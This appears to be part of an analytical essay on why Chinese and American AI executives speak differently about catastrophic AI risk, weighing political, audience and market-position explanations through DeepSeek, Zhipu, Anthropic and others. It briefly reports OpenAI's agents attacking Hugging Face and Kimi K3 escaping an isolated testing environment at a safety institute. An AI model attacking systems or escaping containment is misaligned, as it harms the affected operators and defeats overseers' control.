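| Early November | Tang Jie, Zhipu | Self-improvement will bring new risks for human oversight |
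| November | Yao Shunyu, Tencent | Models will soon be able to do real harm in hacking and biology |
| Mid-November | *Qiushi* | AI could threaten human survival |

Tang's and Yao's remarks loosely fit the politics explanation, that executives shift their language together after the official line changes. The remarks came about four months after Xi's speech, and both discussed dangers that Chinese executives had seldom raised. But the date of Li's report shows that Tang made his remarks about two weeks before the *Qiushi* article, so the article can't have prompted him. He had also signed the Venice statement on catastrophic risk in 2024, long before Xi raised the subject.

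The timing of Xi's speech makes its effect hard to isolate. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the week before the conference, and OpenAI disclosed its role shortly afterwards. A Chinese executive who became more cautious that summer may have been responding to Xi, to the attack or to both.

American executives heard about the same attack but did not answer to Xi, so if his speech had a large effect of its own, Chinese executives' language should have changed more than the Americans' did. It seems to have changed less. By the end of November, Amodei and Altman had each published proposals for limiting superintelligence, while Tang and Yao had acknowledged some risks. Political restraint on the Chinese executives could still explain the difference, but if so, Xi's speech evidently did not remove it.

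No Chinese founder is publicly known to have adopted *Qiushi*'s language about human survival by early December. Only three weeks had passed, and official publications were sending mixed signals, so an executive who read them could reasonably have decided to say nothing. *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI*, published by Global Times in late November, ridiculed an American prediction that China would soon panic about AI and described the Chinese debate as "more clear-eyed" than America's argument over whether to slow development "arbitrarily".

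### A president hostile to restraint

American executives also depend on their government. They want power plants, export rules and laws that suit them. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. These interests give executives a reason to talk about beating China, as OpenAI did in its 2025 letter to the White House while asking for lighter regulation.

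The American government can punish AI companies too. Schneider said in July 2026 that the first real global effect of government action on an AI model provider had been Donald Trump "taking Claude Fable offline", according to ChinaTalk. He also quoted Dean Ball's description of American policy as a "de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime" for frontier models. By Schneider's account, the American government had by mid-2026 interfered with a leading model more dramatically than the Chinese government had, yet American executives were still the ones warning about extinction. A government's power to punish a company is therefore a poor guide to how freely the company's leaders will speak.

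A supporter of the politics explanation could reply that American companies can fight back by suing, lobbying Congress and appealing to the press, while Ma had no comparable protection. This distinction is reasonable, and it makes the explanation easier to test, because it predicts that American executives will defy their government when they disagree with it.

Trump rejected calls for restraint in September 2026, but Amodei and Altman still published further proposals in November. They partly accommodated Trump's concerns, since Amodei continued to insist that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Politics may therefore better explain how American executives justify caution than whether they call for it.

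American executives may also say less in public than they believe, though they face nothing like China's censorship. Amodei said in an interview quoted in The Tribune's *TechTonic* that the industry had stayed silent about the dangers for too long. The newspaper also cites Anthropic's head of alignment as saying that many executives privately put the chance of an AI catastrophe this decade above 10%. This is a secondhand claim about unnamed executives.

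### What Liang told his investors

Liang's leaked meeting of May 2026 is the best test of whether audiences shape what executives say, although his exact wording is uncertain and the meeting took place almost two years after his last interview.

| Subject | In his public interviews, 2023–2024 | To investors, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | DeepSeek's destination | Still the goal, ahead of profit |
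| Commerce | Cloud services are not the main goal | Business sales could soon produce a profit |
| China's position | Chinese models need about four times the computing power for the same result | America leads, mainly because it has more computing power |
| Sources of chips | Little detail | Huawei's allocation to DeepSeek, and "noncompliant chips" |
| Dangers of AGI | Hardly mentioned | Not mentioned |

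Liang's goal barely changed. According to a person who attended the meeting or knew about it, he repeatedly stressed AGI and said DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent (Jiang and Chen, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip*).

He did adapt his account of the business for investors. ChinaTalk reports that he told them business customers were DeepSeek's biggest source of revenue, and apparently gave a hypothetical figure of hundreds of millions of dollars for this year. He said growth there might soon make the company profitable and prepare it for a successful share offering. According to ChinaTalk, his remark that the government would not give DeepSeek "a single cent" was probably also meant to assure investors that he would manage the money soundly. Taken literally, the remark is hard to reconcile with a state fund joining his backers.

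The frankest part of the meeting concerned chips. According to ChinaTalk, Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 processors, fewer than it had sold to larger internet companies. Liang reportedly said those companies needed Huawei's chips more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". This is weak evidence of what DeepSeek bought, because it is an isolated phrase in a machine-made transcript. If the quote is accurate, Liang would have had good reason not to say it in public, where it could attract investigators in Washington and criticism in Beijing.

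The meeting therefore partly supports the audience explanation. Liang told investors more about money and chips than he told the public, but he gave both the same account of his goal and mentioned extinction to neither. His silence in the private meeting is evidence against the idea that he strongly fears AGI and hides it only from officials. It is weaker evidence about whether he hides such a fear from investors, since a founder asking for money has little reason to bring up the risk of extinction.

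Liang also depended on these investors less than most founders do. Jiang and Chen report that people had expected China's state-backed chip fund to lead the round, but Liang put in more than anyone else. That left him free to tell the other investors that DeepSeek would not chase short-term profit.

### After the leak

DeepSeek, which had said little in public, responded to the leak by putting off a large funding deal. It had been seeking at least 10 billion yuan in a second round, at a valuation of at least 480 billion yuan before the new money. In late July, some prospective investors expected to sign agreements within days, but the company told them they would not. Fan and Li reported that the leak was only part of the reason, and that the company might resume the deal later. It is unclear whether it did.

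DeepSeek had also begun preparing for a share offering and might have filed for one as early as 2026. ChinaTalk later reported that Liang was so furious about the leak that he delayed those plans again. According to ChinaTalk, he reacted this way because he demands complete trust from his backers and concluded that at least one of them didn't trust his plan.

DeepSeek could afford to suspend the funding talks, though a poorer founder might have had to keep negotiating. DeepSeek had closed a much larger first round only weeks earlier, and at the terms under discussion, 10 billion yuan would have bought about 2% of the company.

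This reaction is better evidence that Liang wants to control who hears him than that he says different things to different people. No published account reports that officials punished him for the remarks or told him to suspend the round. He may still have feared official attention, particularly because Chinese media had focused on China's lag and its dependence on Nvidia. ChinaTalk describes him as trying to protect DeepSeek by managing its image at home. He told investors that the company was made up of "regular people" working as a team, and he discouraged anyone from treating its researchers as heroes.

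### Recruits and shareholders

Employees and recruits may influence what leaders say about AI's dangers more than investors do. Many researchers at American labs take the risk of human extinction seriously, and some have resigned over it. A chief executive who dismissed that risk could lose people he needs, so Amodei has a professional reason to discuss it as well as any personal one.

Chinese researchers seem to prefer a different message. Liu said he joined DeepSeek and stayed because it makes powerful AI cheap and open to everyone. He compared Anthropic controlling AGI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. ChinaTalk found the comments on his post overwhelmingly supportive, and some readers dismissed Amodei's warnings as alarmism. A Chinese founder who sounded like Amodei might therefore alienate the engineers he wanted to hire.

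These online comments suggest why Liang's case for open weights appeals to recruits, but they come from people who chose to respond to one viral post, so they can't show what most Chinese researchers think. If the audience explanation is right, founders should emphasise openness more when they are hiring. Job advertisements and conference talks could help test this.

When AI companies offer shares, they also address investors. Anthropic and Zhipu both pitched investors on prospects that alarm many people. In its filing, Anthropic reportedly treated knowledge workers' pay as a potential market, and Zhipu raised money partly for recursive self-improvement.

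Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The risk sections of their listing documents would be fairer to compare with Anthropic's filing than interviews are, since all three companies have a legal reason to disclose what might hurt shareholders. If Zhipu's document warned about loss of control, that would suggest its leaders consider the danger real enough to disclose, even if they rarely discuss it on stage. But lawyers often include remote risks to protect the company from lawsuits, so the length of a warning would be weak evidence of how likely anyone thinks the danger is.

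### Do followers warn less than leaders?

According to the market position explanation, a company that leads in AI has more reason to talk about catastrophe than one trying to catch up. The leader's products are the ones that might become dangerous, and governments are more likely to listen to it. If this is right, American companies that are behind should sound like Chinese ones, and the strongest Chinese companies should sound more like OpenAI and Anthropic.

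| Company | Position in 2026 | What its leaders have said about catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | At the frontier | Repeated warnings |
| xAI | Behind them | Musk puts the risk as high as 20% |
| Meta | Behind them | No signature on the 2023 extinction statement; a warning in 2026 |
| Zhipu | Among China's leaders | Tang describes risks to human oversight |
| Moonshot | Among China's leaders | Yang says fear must not stop progress |
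| DeepSeek | Among China's leaders | Liang does not publicly warn of catastrophe |

The American followers fit the prediction badly. Alexandr Wang's November post was at least as alarming as most statements from OpenAI. Common Dreams reports that he imagined a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than people in every field, and questioned the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. He also wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Meta was behind OpenAI both in 2023, when it did not sign the extinction statement, and in 2026, when Wang warned about superintelligence, so its market position can't easily explain the change. Wang's arrival at Meta in 2025 and the recent progress in AI are more likely reasons.

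Musk is an even clearer exception. In March 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest models, and he launched xAI a few months later. A new company would benefit if its rivals paused. But a slowdown can help a leader stay ahead as well as help a follower catch up. Unless the explanation specifies which motive should be stronger, almost any statement about slowing down will appear to support it.

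The strongest Chinese companies don't fit much better. In July 2026 ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria said that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 had shown that America was not pulling away. In August, according to NDTV, Kimi K3 escaped an isolated testing environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Moonshot later reduced the hacking abilities of a new model, but Moonshot's Yang is not known to have warned of extinction.

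Zhipu best fits the market position explanation. Tang warned in January that the gap with America might be widening. In June he told Musk on X that China would match Anthropic's Mythos before the end of the year, ChinaTalk reports. In August his company delayed publishing a model's weights for safety reasons, and in November he discussed the dangers of self-improvement. The explanation predicts this order for a company approaching the frontier. But Tang was also speaking to different people in January and June, and he had signed a warning about catastrophe when Zhipu was much further behind.

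Market position may affect what executives say indirectly, through the government. Lu told DigiChina that officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern when Chinese models lagged, and that their language changed as those models approached the frontier. If she is right, the political and market explanations partly overlap, because better Chinese models make officials more willing to discuss loss of control, which makes it safer for executives to discuss it too.

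### Modesty and Nvidia chips

A leader's position can also affect how far behind he claims to be. After the AGI-Next summit in January 2026, an unnamed analyst suggested that the speakers had given gloomy estimates because they were trying to persuade Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's powerful H200 chips, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026).

The suggestion is plausible. Washington was moving to allow the sales, but China's government wanted companies to use domestic chips, so Beijing's permission also mattered. An executive who told officials that a shortage of computing power was holding China back would give them a reason to approve the imports. Semafor reported that Beijing was already close to approving them, which might mean the companies had less need to lobby, or that their lobbying was working.

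Two details count against this as a full explanation. Yao thought China needed to make its own advanced chips, an argument that would hardly help a company hoping to import them. In ChinaTalk's translation, he also considered the shortage of people willing to take risks even more important, a problem that buying chips would not solve.

Liang also told his investors in May that computing power was the biggest gap between the two countries. They couldn't approve Nvidia imports, so lobbying does not explain the remark. He did have another motive, since investors would have a reason to give him money if they believed it could close the gap. But in 2024 he also estimated publicly that Chinese models were less efficient than American ones. The executives more likely believed they were behind and found the fact useful than invented it for officials.

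### What each explanation leaves over

| Contrast | Where an explanation helps | What it leaves over |
|---|---|---|
| American executives present AI as a race with China | Politics: the language suits what Washington wants to hear | Amodei and Altman also defied Trump by calling for limits |
| Chinese founders rarely warn of extinction | Politics: a founder can't easily blame the danger on foreigners | Party publications now discuss it, but founders have not adopted their language |
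| Liang discussed profits and chips much more freely in private | Audience: investors needed a business case and the public did not | His goal stayed the same, and he was silent about danger in both settings |
| Altman calls for limits in an essay, then celebrates progress to customers | Audience: he was addressing different people a day apart | He may hold both views |
| Chinese executives admit that they trail | Market position: they have much less computing power | Yao still gave China a high chance of leading |
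| OpenAI and Baidu changed their policies on open weights | Market position: both responded to DeepSeek's success | DeepSeek and Anthropic kept their policies as their positions changed |

Politics and audience can explain why an executive avoids or emphasises a subject, but they explain less when two people face the same pressures and say different things. Tang and Yang both run prominent Chinese AI companies that need investors, recruits and official approval. At the same summit, Tang was willing to discuss machines becoming conscious, while Yang argued that fear must not stop AGI. Neither man's later conduct suggests that he was just saying what his audience wanted to hear.

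The same difficulty arises within DeepSeek. The investors may explain part of Liang's silence about danger, but Chen Deli could have given the officials in Wuzhen a cheerful speech. The simplest remaining explanation is that Chen is more worried than Liang.
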